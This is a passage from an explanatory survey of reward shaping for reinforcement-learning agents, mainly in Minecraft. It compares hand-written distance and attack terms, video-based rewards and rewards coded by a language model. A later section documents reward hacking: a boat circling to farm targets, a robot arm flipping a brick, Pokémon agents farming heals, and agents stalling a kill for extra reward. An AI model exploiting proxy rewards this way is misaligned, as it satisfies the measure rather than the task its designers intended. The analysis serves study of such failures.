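MineDojo's rule of restarting the distance record after each hit can also reward the agent for delaying the kill. Whether chasing is worthwhile depends on the value at which the record restarts, which MineDojo doesn't give. Suppose the agent begins the episode 10 blocks from the cow and hits it from 2 blocks away. The cow then runs until it is 8 blocks away, and the agent follows to within 2 blocks again.

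| Where the record restarts | Paid straight after the hit | Paid for the chase |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the moment of the hit (2 blocks) | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest distance after the hit (8 blocks) | 0 | 6 |
| Distance at the start of the episode (10 blocks) | 8 | 0 |

Resetting the record to the distance of the hit changes nothing, because the record is still 2 blocks when the cow runs away. Resetting it to the initial distance gives the agent a bonus for the hit but doesn't reward the chase. To reward the chase, the program has to let the record rise while the cow is escaping, then reward the agent when it gains on the cow.

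This last version also removes the fixed limit on the distance term, because the agent can earn more by chasing the cow after every hit that doesn't kill it. Killing the cow takes from two strong hits to seven weak ones, which allows one to six chases. If the cow runs 6 blocks each time, the chases add between 6 and 36 points.

At MineDojo's weights, this extra reward accumulates too slowly to make delaying the kill worthwhile. A player walks about 0.2 blocks per step, so closing in on a stationary cow earns 0.2 points per step at the hunting task's weight of 1. With the milking task's weight of 10, the hunting agent would earn about 2 points per step while closing in, roughly what it loses per step by delaying the kill. Its average would be lower because it earns no distance reward while the cow is getting away.

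### Rewarding damage instead of hits

Instead of counting hits, a designer could reward the damage they do. Let $h_t$ be the cow's remaining health after step $t$, and set the potential to $-h_t$. Leaving out the discount factor for the moment, the shaping term and its total are

$$f_t = h_{t-1} - h_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = h_0 - h_T.$$

The agent earns 1 point for each health point the cow loses and would lose 1 point for each one the cow regained. Killing the cow earns 10 points in total, whether it takes two strong hits or seven weak ones. With a diamond sword and good timing, the first hit earns 7 points and the second earns the remaining 3. MineDojo's reward of 5 points per hit also totals 10 for two strong hits, but it lets the agent earn more by hitting weakly.

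The potential also avoids most of the detector's errors. Breaking leaves or hitting a sheep earns no reward unless the cow is also hurt. Swinging at a cow during its half-second of immunity also earns no reward.

Without the discount factor, the term is bounded but not neutral, since an agent that wounds the cow and then loses track of it keeps the 7 points. The exact version is $h_{t-1} - \gamma h_t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first strong blow earns 7.03 points, and each step spent near a cow with 3 health points left earns 0.03. The potential must be zero when an episode ends. This is already true if the cow is dead, but if time runs out first, the designer has to set the potential to zero. Every policy then collects a discounted total of 10 points, including one that never touches the cow.

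An inexperienced agent still gets an immediate reward for its first successful hit, but that reward doesn't help the agent find the cow or learn to face it. Plan4MC's 90 points for a well-aimed hit put more emphasis on facing the target, but a miss earns nothing under either reward.

Minecraft generally hides the health of ordinary animals from the player, so the simulator has to supply it during training for a health potential to work. The simulator also has to track which cow the number belongs to. Suppose the program always uses the nearest cow, and the agent has wounded one down to 3 health points. If a healthy cow then wanders closer, the potential falls from −3 to −10 and the agent loses 7 points. It gets them back when the wounded cow is nearest again, so the total is still correct, but the sudden loss could mislead the agent during training. Adding up the health of all the cows present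 at the start would avoid the problem, but the agent would then also earn points for wounding cows it didn't need to kill.

### Targets that recover

Most creatures in Minecraft don't recover health on their own, so the penalty for healing rarely matters. Tamed horses, dogs and cats are exceptions, because a player can heal them with food. An agent that earned points for each hit on a tamed horse could feed the horse between hits and keep earning points. With the health potential, the agent would lose as many points by feeding the horse as it could earn from the next hits.

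SMAC, a benchmark for training teams of agents, uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, have shields that absorb damage and recharge without the agent's help if nobody hits them for a while. In a battle with these units, a reward for damaging shields would be unbounded if there were no penalty when they recharge, much like the reward for hitting the reappearing targets in the boat race described under documented cases.

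The incentive to delay again depends on the discount factor. Suppose an enemy's shield absorbs 50 points of damage and recharges in 100 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each point of damage. By the formula for extra hits, waiting for one more recharge is worthwhile if the reward for winning is below 29 at $\gamma = 0.99$, or below 475 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A winning reward of 200 would remove the incentive at the lower discount factor but not at the higher one. The calculation leaves out the danger from the enemy's attacks, and it isn't evidence that any trained StarCraft agent has learned to wait for shields.

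Including the shield in the potential removes the net gain from breaking it repeatedly, since the agent loses 50 points while the shield recharges and regains them by breaking it again. Setting those losses to zero would bring the loop back, with 50 new points for the agent after every recharge. A designer might be tempted to do this because it seems unfair to penalise the agent when an enemy recovers.

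## How much the terms help, and what now replaces them

The clearest test of hand-written terms in Minecraft covers eight MineDojo tasks. Fan and colleagues trained some agents on the success reward alone and others with their distance and attack terms added. They ran each training setup with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and tested every agent in 200 episodes per task. The table gives the average success rate and the spread between seeds, in percent.

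| Hand-written terms | Task | With the terms | Success reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Milk a cow | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Distance | Shear a sheep | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Distance and attack | Hunt a cow | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Distance and attack | Hunt a sheep | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Attack | Fight a spider | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Attack | Fight a zombie | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
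| Attack | Fight a zombie pigman | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Attack | Fight an enderman | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Across the eight tasks, agents averaged 44.6 percent with the terms and 7.2 percent without them. The terms helped most with farm animals, which don't come to the player. Spiders and zombies approach the player, so even without the terms, an agent that swings a diamond sword at random will sometimes win and can then learn from the success reward. The attack term did almost nothing against endermen. It gives no reward until the agent lands a hit, and endermen are hard to hit because they can teleport.

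### How much depends on the seed

A test of 200 episodes has a sampling error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, so most of the spread in the table must come from differences between training runs. For milking, an average of 62.8 with a spread of 40.1 is possible only if one of the three agents succeeded in about 20 percent of its episodes or fewer, and another in at least 86 percent. The same reward therefore produced agents of very different skill. Even the weakest must have succeeded in at least about 6 percent of its episodes, while all three agents trained without the distance term failed every time.

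In the spider task, by contrast, the three agents trained with the attack term performed similarly, while those trained on the success reward alone varied widely. At least one agent trained without the term must have won about two thirds of its fights. A researcher who had trained only that agent might have concluded that the attack term was hardly worth adding.

Fan and colleagues didn't test the distance and attack terms separately on the hunting tasks, so it's unclear from these figures which term led the agents to learn to hunt. They also trained one agent on all four animal tasks, so progress on milking may have helped with hunting.

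The training method probably made the terms more effective too. Besides PPO, every agent used self-imitation, storing its good episodes and learning to copy them. It stored every successful episode, plus any failed one whose return was at least two standard deviations above the average of those already stored. An agent with hand-written terms could therefore learn from its most promising failures, while an agent with only the success reward had little worth copying until it first succeeded. The same rule would let an agent copy an episode that collected a lot of shaping reward but never finished the task.

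### What Plan4MC's results can show

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 longer tasks, with 30 episodes per task. The tasks fall into four sets of ten, which involve cutting trees, mining stone, mining iron ore and dealing with animals. The table gives each set's average success rate in percent.

| Agent | Trees | Stone | Iron ore | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan4MC | 41.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 |
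| Plan4MC without its finding skill | 18.7 | 9.7 | 24.3 | 17.0 |
| Plan4MC's skills with a language model as planner | 26.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| Plan4MC without replanning after a failure | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| MineAgent | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |

MineAgent is the baseline without separate skills. It trains on each whole task with PPO and self-imitation, and its shaping reward comes from MineCLIP, the video-scoring model that also helped train Plan4MC's combat skills. Plan4MC beats MineAgent on every task set, by a wide margin on the first three.

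We can't confidently credit much of this to the hand-written terms. The first four agents in the table all use the same trained skills, and so the same distance, depth and attack terms, but their scores differ widely. Replacing Plan4MC's planner with a language model cut its success rate on the iron tasks from 26.7 to 3.0 percent. Preventing Plan4MC from replanning after a failure cut that rate to zero.

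The closest thing to a test of the terms is a comparison of MineAgent with Plan4MC without its finding skill. On the tree tasks, MineAgent succeeded 0.3 percent of the time and this version of Plan4MC 18.7 percent. Plan4MC's log-cutting skill had a distance term as its only shaping reward. But Plan4MC also split the work into short skills, trained each one close to its target and kept the best version of each.

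Agents do much better when they start close to the target. In an earlier experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the same skills with the same kinds of reward from two starting distances. Agents that started further away never learned to cut logs, and they milked cows in 40 percent of episodes. Agents that started close by cut logs in 44 percent of episodes and milked cows in 99 percent. In the 40 tasks, the log skill succeeded 33 percent of the time when the finding skill had first brought the agent to a tree, and 5 percent when it had not. Agents evidently learned from the distance term how to handle the last few blocks, but little about how to get that close.

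A designer doesn't need to place targets by hand to get this benefit. Yuan and colleagues retrained the skills by letting the finding skill lead the agent to each target. The new agent did better on three of the four task sets, scoring 54.3 percent on the tree tasks, but did worse on iron ore, at 19.7 percent.

On simple hunts, the hand-written terms made no clear difference to the final result. Plan4MC got beef in 43 percent of episodes and mutton in 33 percent. MineAgent, which had neither a distance nor an attack term, got beef in 33 percent and mutton in 35 percent. With 30 episodes per task, a gap of ten points could easily be chance. But MineAgent trained for 7 million steps on each task, as many as Plan4MC used for all its skills together, so the terms may still have saved a lot of training.

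The evidence is weakest for the depth terms. Plan4MC made an iron ingot in 47 percent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 17 percent, so its digging skill does find ore. But these tasks used the same sped-up digging as training, and no version of the agent was trained to dig without the depth terms.

Yuan and colleagues did test the distance term on its own for one skill, milking. They trained the skill with different combinations of rewards, using three seeds, and their learning curves show that both the distance term and the MineCLIP reward helped. Even so, the milking skill they put into Plan4MC used only the MineCLIP reward.

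### A reward learned from video

MineCLIP was the first serious replacement for hand-written terms in Minecraft. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 short clips from YouTube, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. It learned to give a high score to a clip and a sentence that belong together. During reinforcement learning, it compares the agent's last 16 frames with the task's description and with descriptions of other tasks, and pays

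$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\; 0\right).$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the frames match the right description out of $N$, and $1/N$ is the score for a random guess. The designer only has to write "milk a cow", and the simulator doesn't need to supply a distance.

With this reward added to the success reward, agents averaged 37.2 percent on the eight tasks, against 44.6 percent with the hand-written terms. They did much better at hunting cows (83.5 against 48.3 percent) and much worse at shearing sheep (12.1 against 52.3) and hunting them (8.1 against 41.9). Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall and called the two kinds of reward comparable. But with only eight tasks and such large differences in both directions, they could have missed a substantial advantage for either.

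MineCLIP rewards the agent for the current match at every step, which is a reward in level form. When Fan and colleagues tried a difference form, $P_t - P_{t-1}$, success fell from 64.5 to 7.6 percent at milking and from 83.5 percent to zero at hunting cows. One likely reason is that successive scores share 15 of their 16 frames, so the true change between steps is tiny and random error in the scores can exceed it. The simulator's distances have much less random error, so the difference form suits them better. Fan and colleagues did use the difference form for motionless targets such as portals, because agents rewarded in level form stared at them from afar.

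MineCLIP's greatest advantage is that it works on tasks for which nobody can write a distance term. Agents trained with MineCLIP as their only reward dug holes in 91.6 percent of episodes and laid carpet in 97.6 percent. But MineCLIP was also used to classify episodes as successes or failures. Its classifications agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 sample episodes per task, but if an agent had learned to exploit the reward, MineCLIP would probably also classify its failures as successes.

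Later studies got very different results from the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained with the official MineCLIP hunted cows successfully in only 11.6 percent of episodes. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) reports 3.8 percent. The groups set up their tasks and training differently, and Jiang and Lu trained a separate agent for each animal. The drop from 83.5 to 3.8 percent is still a strong reason not to compare success rates across papers.

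### Judging distance from the picture

According to both of these later studies, MineCLIP has trouble with hunting because it recognises a cow on the screen but gives about the same score whether the cow is near or far. The agent therefore gets little extra reward for approaching the cow, which it has to do again after each blow. Both studies instead tied the reward to how large the target looks, which restores the distance term without the simulator's lidar.

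Jiang and colleagues did this by retraining the model as CLIP4MC. When the target looked small in a training clip, they swapped the clip for one that didn't match, with a probability of up to one half. The model learned to give lower scores to distant targets. In 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between the reward and the cow's apparent size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP.

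Jiang and Lu instead calculated a "focal reward" from the picture. A modified MineCLIP divides the screen into patches and marks those that seem to show the target. The reward is

$$f_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{i,t}\,k_i,$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if patch $i$ shows the target and 0 if not, and $k_i$ is a weight that falls from about 1 at the centre of the screen to little more than a tenth in the corners. The agent earns more as the cow gets larger and closer to the centre, so the formula rewards approaching and aiming together.

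The two studies used different set-ups, so each new reward is comparable only with the MineCLIP result from its own study. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Animal hunted | MineCLIP, 2023 study | CLIP4MC, 2023 study | Success reward alone, 2024 study | MineCLIP, 2024 study | Focal reward, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 45.9 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
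| Pig | 1.5 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

Part of CLIP4MC's gain came from cleaner training data. MineCLIP retrained on the same cleaned videos reached 17.3 percent on cows and 15.3 percent on chickens. CLIP4MC was at most slightly better than the official MineCLIP on milking, shearing and fighting, where the agent doesn't have to keep chasing its target. The exception was fighting zombies, where CLIP4MC reached 70.4 percent and the official MineCLIP 57.4 percent.

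Aiming also mattered. When Jiang and Lu put two cows in the world and gave every patch the same weight, success fell from 67.0 to 14.5 percent. They suggest that the agent then tries to keep both cows in view and so approaches neither. Plan4MC's attack term also rewards aiming, but only when a hit lands. The focal reward starts long before the first hit.

Apparent size guides the agent less evenly than distance does. A cow at 20 blocks covers about a hundredth of the area it covers at 2 blocks, so the agent gains very little from its first steps towards a distant cow and a lot from its last. The focal reward is also a level-form term, so an agent can collect it by standing still. Jiang and Lu gave it a weight of 5, so a cow that fills a fifth of the screen gives up to 1 point per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, watching that cow forever would be worth up to 100 points, and if the success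 reward were smaller than that, watching could earn more reward than killing. Their agents killed cows in 71.3 percent of episodes, so any such incentive did not usually prevent the kill.

Neither study included agents that used the simulator's true distance, so it remains unknown how much performance, if any, a designer loses by estimating distance from the picture. Estimating it this way has the practical advantage of not requiring access to the game's internal state.

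### Reward code from a language model

A language model can also write the distance term. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of available measurements, including the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, the agent's health and its past positions. GPT-4 wrote a reward function in Python, then checked the code for mistakes in response to a second prompt. After the agent had trained, the researchers used a third prompt to have GPT-4 read the last moments of failed episodes and suggest changes, then repeated the cycle.

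For the task of approaching a tree, GPT-4's code stored the distance at each step and rewarded the agent for getting closer than on the step before, which is much the same idea the human designers had. The difference is that GPT-4 also made the revisions. When the agent searching for diamonds moved back and forth to collect a reward for moving, GPT-4 changed the code to reward unvisited places. When the agent kept dying in lava, GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down to avoid the penalty, so GPT-4 added a limit on doing that. A human designer could have made the same repairs, but would have had to watch the failures and work out their causes.

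Li and colleagues didn't let GPT-4 choose the size of the payments. Whatever numbers its code produced, the agent received

$$R_t = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}_t) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense}_t),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The sparse part covers success and disasters such as death, and the dense part covers progress.

This keeps the numbers simple but has two drawbacks. First, the success reward is only ten times the largest progress reward. If an agent can earn that progress reward on every step, the stalling condition requires the success reward to be at least 100 times as large as the progress reward at a discount factor of 0.99. Second, the rounding destroys the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. Suppose an agent approaches a tree in four short steps and returns to its starting point in two long ones.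 The changes in distance cancel, but the agent receives 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points for the round trip. The rounding could therefore make even a perfect potential-based term written by GPT-4 exploitable.

The method still handled long tasks. Li and colleagues report that their agent obtained a diamond in 36.5 percent of attempts. That task includes finding wood, making tools, digging down and searching for ore. Language models therefore now do much of the writing and repairing of reward terms, though the agent still trains on these terms.

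### Paying for results, with human play as a guide

Another approach is to reward only results, after using recordings of human play to train the agent to the point where it can reach them. OpenAI's VPT agent first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of YouTube video. Baker and colleagues then trained it further with limited rewards for each new kind of item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Because these rewards don't depend on how the agent moves, it gets nothing for walking back and forth or standing beside a tree.

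These item rewards did almost nothing for an agent that started from random behaviour, but an agent that started from imitation went on to craft diamond tools. Since the rewards were the same, the improvement came from the human habits the second agent had learned. Dharna and colleagues give the example of not leaving a crafting table behind, which takes time now but helps later. Agents can still exploit item rewards, and a glitch let some collect the reward for a crafting table without making a usable one. An agent that had practised the early game from correct human examples was less likely to do this.

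*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced Dreamer 4 in 2025. The agent learns a model of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then trains inside that model without playing the real game. Its 20 training tasks have sparse rewards for events such as mining a log, placing a furnace or crafting an iron pickaxe. None of them rewards distance, depth or hits, although the agent still has to dig deep underground to find diamonds.

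The experiments measure what imitation achieves alone and how much reward adds. The first agent below only copied human actions, using what it had learned from predicting the videos. The second is the same agent after practice with the sparse rewards. Each played 1,000 one-hour episodes, starting with nothing.

| Item obtained, percent of episodes | Imitation only | After practice with sparse rewards |
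|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent learned to get the early items almost entirely through imitation. This included finding and cutting trees, which Plan4MC used distance terms to teach. The sparse rewards helped with the harder items and reduced the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. VPT's imitation-only version, tested in the same way, never made even a wooden pickaxe.

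Sparse rewards work here partly because the agent rarely starts far from a reward. Each practice run begins from a moment in a human recording, and half of the training clips lead to one of the 20 rewarded events. This has much the same effect as placing a cow beside Plan4MC's agent. The researchers also limit how far the agent can drift from human behaviour, and during tests they guide it through a fixed list of 25 instructions, from cutting ten logs to mining diamonds. The recordings and the list now provide the knowledge that designers used to build into the reward.

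Dreamer 4 and Auto MC-Reward faced very different tasks, so their success rates for diamonds, 0.7 percent and 36.5 percent, are not directly comparable. Dreamer 4 never practised in the real game and had to craft items with the mouse through the game's menus, whereas Auto MC-Reward used MineDojo, which lets an agent craft an item with a single action.

### Agents that write programs

The strongest Minecraft result so far used no shaping terms. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four copies of a general-purpose coding agent received a one-paragraph instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. In 2022, Fan and colleagues had listed defeating the dragon as one of MineDojo's distant goals.

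These agents used the same kind of information as a distance term, but they got it through code instead of a reward. The Mineflayer software library gave them the exact positions of blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, and planned walking routes around obstacles. An agent could write a program to walk to some coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. When an agent can get distances directly from the simulator, it doesn't need a distance reward to slowly learn to walk towards things.

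The dragon fight also shows a limitation of attack terms. Ten crystals kept restoring the dragon's health, so an agent rewarded for each hit could have kept earning points without ever winning. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals were the problem and worked out how to reach them. The team then destroyed all ten, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one.

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run on Easy difficulty, by a model with a lot of prior knowledge about Minecraft, so the reliability of the result is unknown. They also note that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. Their agents acted through programs that typically ran for half a minute, with ready-made commands for walking and attacking. An agent that has to control its movements several times a second still needs some way to learn them.

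Most recent work on that kind of control has also turned to recordings. In its survey of Minecraft research, *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) lists policies that learn directly from recorded play alongside agents built on language models or vision-language models. A policy that copies recorded play needs no reward for distance or anything else.

Reinforcement learning researchers still use hand-designed reward terms. In 2026, Matthews and colleagues used a reward for going up in NetHack, where their agents had to learn by trial and error, without demonstrations to copy.

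Another reason to keep using the terms is that they can work with little computing power. Plan4MC's skills took 7 million steps of training in total, or about a week on one graphics card at the speed Yuan and colleagues report. Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of recorded play and between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. A group with a single graphics card, no recordings to learn from and a simulator that reports distances can still use a hand-written distance term to get an agent to its first success without much computing.

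## Documented cases of exploited shaping

Designers usually add a shaping term because, in the behaviour seen so far, it rises as the agent gets closer to finishing the task. They assume that training will preserve this link, so an agent that collects more of the term will also do more of the task.

The premise about training is the weak one. A designer can watch some episodes to check that the term rises with progress, but can't check behaviour the agent hasn't learned yet. Suppose an untrained agent plays 1,000 episodes. In 50 of them it wanders up to a cow and earns 10 points, and in five of those it also gets milk. In one other episode, a faulty distance reading gives it 500 points for turning its head. A designer who watches 20 episodes has a 2 percent chance of seeing the faulty one. PPO trains on all 1,000 and makes the actions that earned 500 points much more likely, so after enough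 training they become the agent's normal behaviour.

The bicycle's reward had the same weakness, since riding towards the goal was a good sign until the agent learned to circle.

### When a proxy can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could do without the premise about training altogether. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

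$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no change of policy during training can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

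In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth twice as much to the owner. The owner can safely leave rooms out of the reward only if together they are worth no more than any single room that is still rewarded.

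This robot has eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. A neural network trained with PPO gives each action a probability, which can change by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. Roughly, if two policies tie under the proxy but not under the true reward, a slight change to the worse one can put it ahead on the proxy while it stays behind on the task. Considering only policies that score near the proxy's maximum doesn't avoid the problem.

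Potential-based shaping passes this test because it adds the same total to every policy's return. Most distance and attack terms fail it. For example, under MineDojo's milking reward, with the cow 10 blocks away and without discounting, a policy that always walks up to the cow but never milks it scores 100 points. A policy that walks up and milks the cow in 30 percent of episodes, and stands still in the rest, averages 90 points and so ranks lower.

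Still, the policy with the highest return milks the cow every time, so an agent that learned well would never settle for walking. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their theorem therefore implies that almost no hand-written term is safe in every comparison, but it doesn't identify which terms will cause trouble.

### Correlations that break during training

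Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too restrictive and start from existing behaviour instead. They choose a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and compare the proxy $\tilde R$ with the true reward $R$ over the situations and actions it produces:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \text{mean}(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

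Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward. $\tilde R$ counts as a reasonable proxy if the correlation $\rho$ is positive. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward, but training on the proxy reduced the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

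| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Speed replaces commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Favours cheap treatment over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | Smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |
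| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with simulated human drivers. The reward uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times, since the two normally go together. The trained cars stopped on the slip road and blocked it, which let the many cars already on the motorway go faster but left everyone behind the stopped cars stuck. Human drivers rarely stop on a slip road permanently, so driving data didn't show that the proxy would fail there.

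A reward for attacking has a similar gap. Among players who hunt cows, hits correlate with kills. But few players feed a tamed horse between blows to keep it alive, so a correlation measured on ordinary play would not reveal that an agent could earn reward by repeating that loop.

The definition fits a distance term less well. A base policy that walks straight to a cow and milks it earns distance reward on every walking step, but earns the true reward only on the milking step, which has no distance reward. Compared step by step, the two rewards have a correlation of −1, although approaching the cow is exactly what the agent should do. The correlation becomes positive if the designer counts the success reward as part of the proxy. If the base policy is an untrained agent, the correlation is usually undefined because the true reward is zero at every step. Such an agent also can't do worse at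 the task after training, so nothing it learns could count as reward hacking under this definition.

### A boat and a robot arm

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for finishing it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

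The target points were the game's own score, so this is an exploited proxy rather than an exploited shaping term. But they work like an attack term with no limit, because a target, unlike a dead cow, can return and give points again.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had trouble with terms they had written themselves. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. Their most detailed reward paid the arm at every step, according to how far it had got:

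| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hand approaches the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Hand holds the brick and brings it to the other one | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

These reward terms produced several unexpected failures during their design. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping reward required the brick to be at least 3 centimetres above the table, but the program measured height from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping it earned the reward. In another, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

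Under this reward table, an agent that is still learning to stack can earn more by holding the brick than by letting go. The arm earns 0.5 per step while it holds the brick just above its target, 1 per step if it lets go and the stack stands, and 0.125 if the brick falls beside the hand. Ignoring discounting and the steps in between, letting go is better only if it works more than 43 percent of the time. If holding the brick earned a flat 0.25, the threshold would be 14 percent. But in the paper's experiments from ordinary starting positions, only the detailed reward taught the arm to stack, even though it made stalling more attractive. With the coarser rewards, the arm never got beyond grasping.

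Popov and colleagues don't report how often these failures occurred, but they evidently overcame the failures, because the trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

### Pokémon agents that farmed healing

Pokémon Red is a 1996 game in which the player travels between towns, fights with a team of creatures and restores their health at Pokémon Centers. In 2023 Peter Whidden posted a video of an agent learning to play it, which drew more than 7.5 million views. Whidden later joined the team behind a more systematic study. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with 2 points for each story event or important battle, 0.005 for each new place visited, a reward for gaining levels, and a healing term:

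$$f^{\text{heal}} = 2.5 \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\text{health after}_i - \text{health before}_i}{\text{maximum health}_i}$$

The agent received this term only when health went up. Losing health cost nothing, which is the same omission as in the bicycle's reward.

Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain health from its opponent, learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Zubats drain health too, so both sides kept regaining health and the battles rarely ended. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents took it to a Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward.

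| Starting creature | Healing term | Heals per episode | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | Yes | 12.8 | 85% |
| Squirtle | No | 1.5 | 91% |
| Charmander | Yes | 25.9 | 53% |
| Charmander | No | 2.7 | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399.3 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 8.7 | 26% |
| Human players | – | 23.0 | 100% |

If each of those 399 heals restored a tenth of Bulbasaur's health, the agent would have earned about 100 points from them, the same as the reward for 50 events. The human players completed roughly that many events in the whole test.

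In at least one of the five Charmander runs, the agent stayed near its home town, fought wild creatures there and let the player's mother heal its team. The Squirtle agents mostly avoided such loops under the same reward. Whether a reward formula seriously distorts an agent's behavior can therefore depend on its starting creature's abilities, which testing with only one creature would not have revealed.

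Removing the term also had drawbacks. Without it, Squirtle agents almost never visited a Pokémon Center, which is also where players restart after a defeat. They beat the second gym leader in 7 percent of episodes, compared with 27 percent with the term, although the results varied a lot between runs.

The reward for visiting new places caused a different problem. Without it, the agents saw only about 35 locations and reached no milestones. When Pleines and colleagues made it ten times larger, the agents avoided battles to save time for exploring and beat the first gym leader in 4 percent of episodes. Yet they visited only about 3,300 places, compared with 4,300 under the normal reward. Each completed event adds 2,048 steps to an episode, so fighting would have given them more time to explore, but they overvalued the next few hundred steps and neglected the story.

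### The hallucinated Oracle

The success reward can also have a flaw, and a good shaping term may help an agent find it. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built a shaping reward for NetHack by showing Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, asking which one suggested better progress, and training a reward model on its choices. The reward model gave high scores to messages such as "The door opens."

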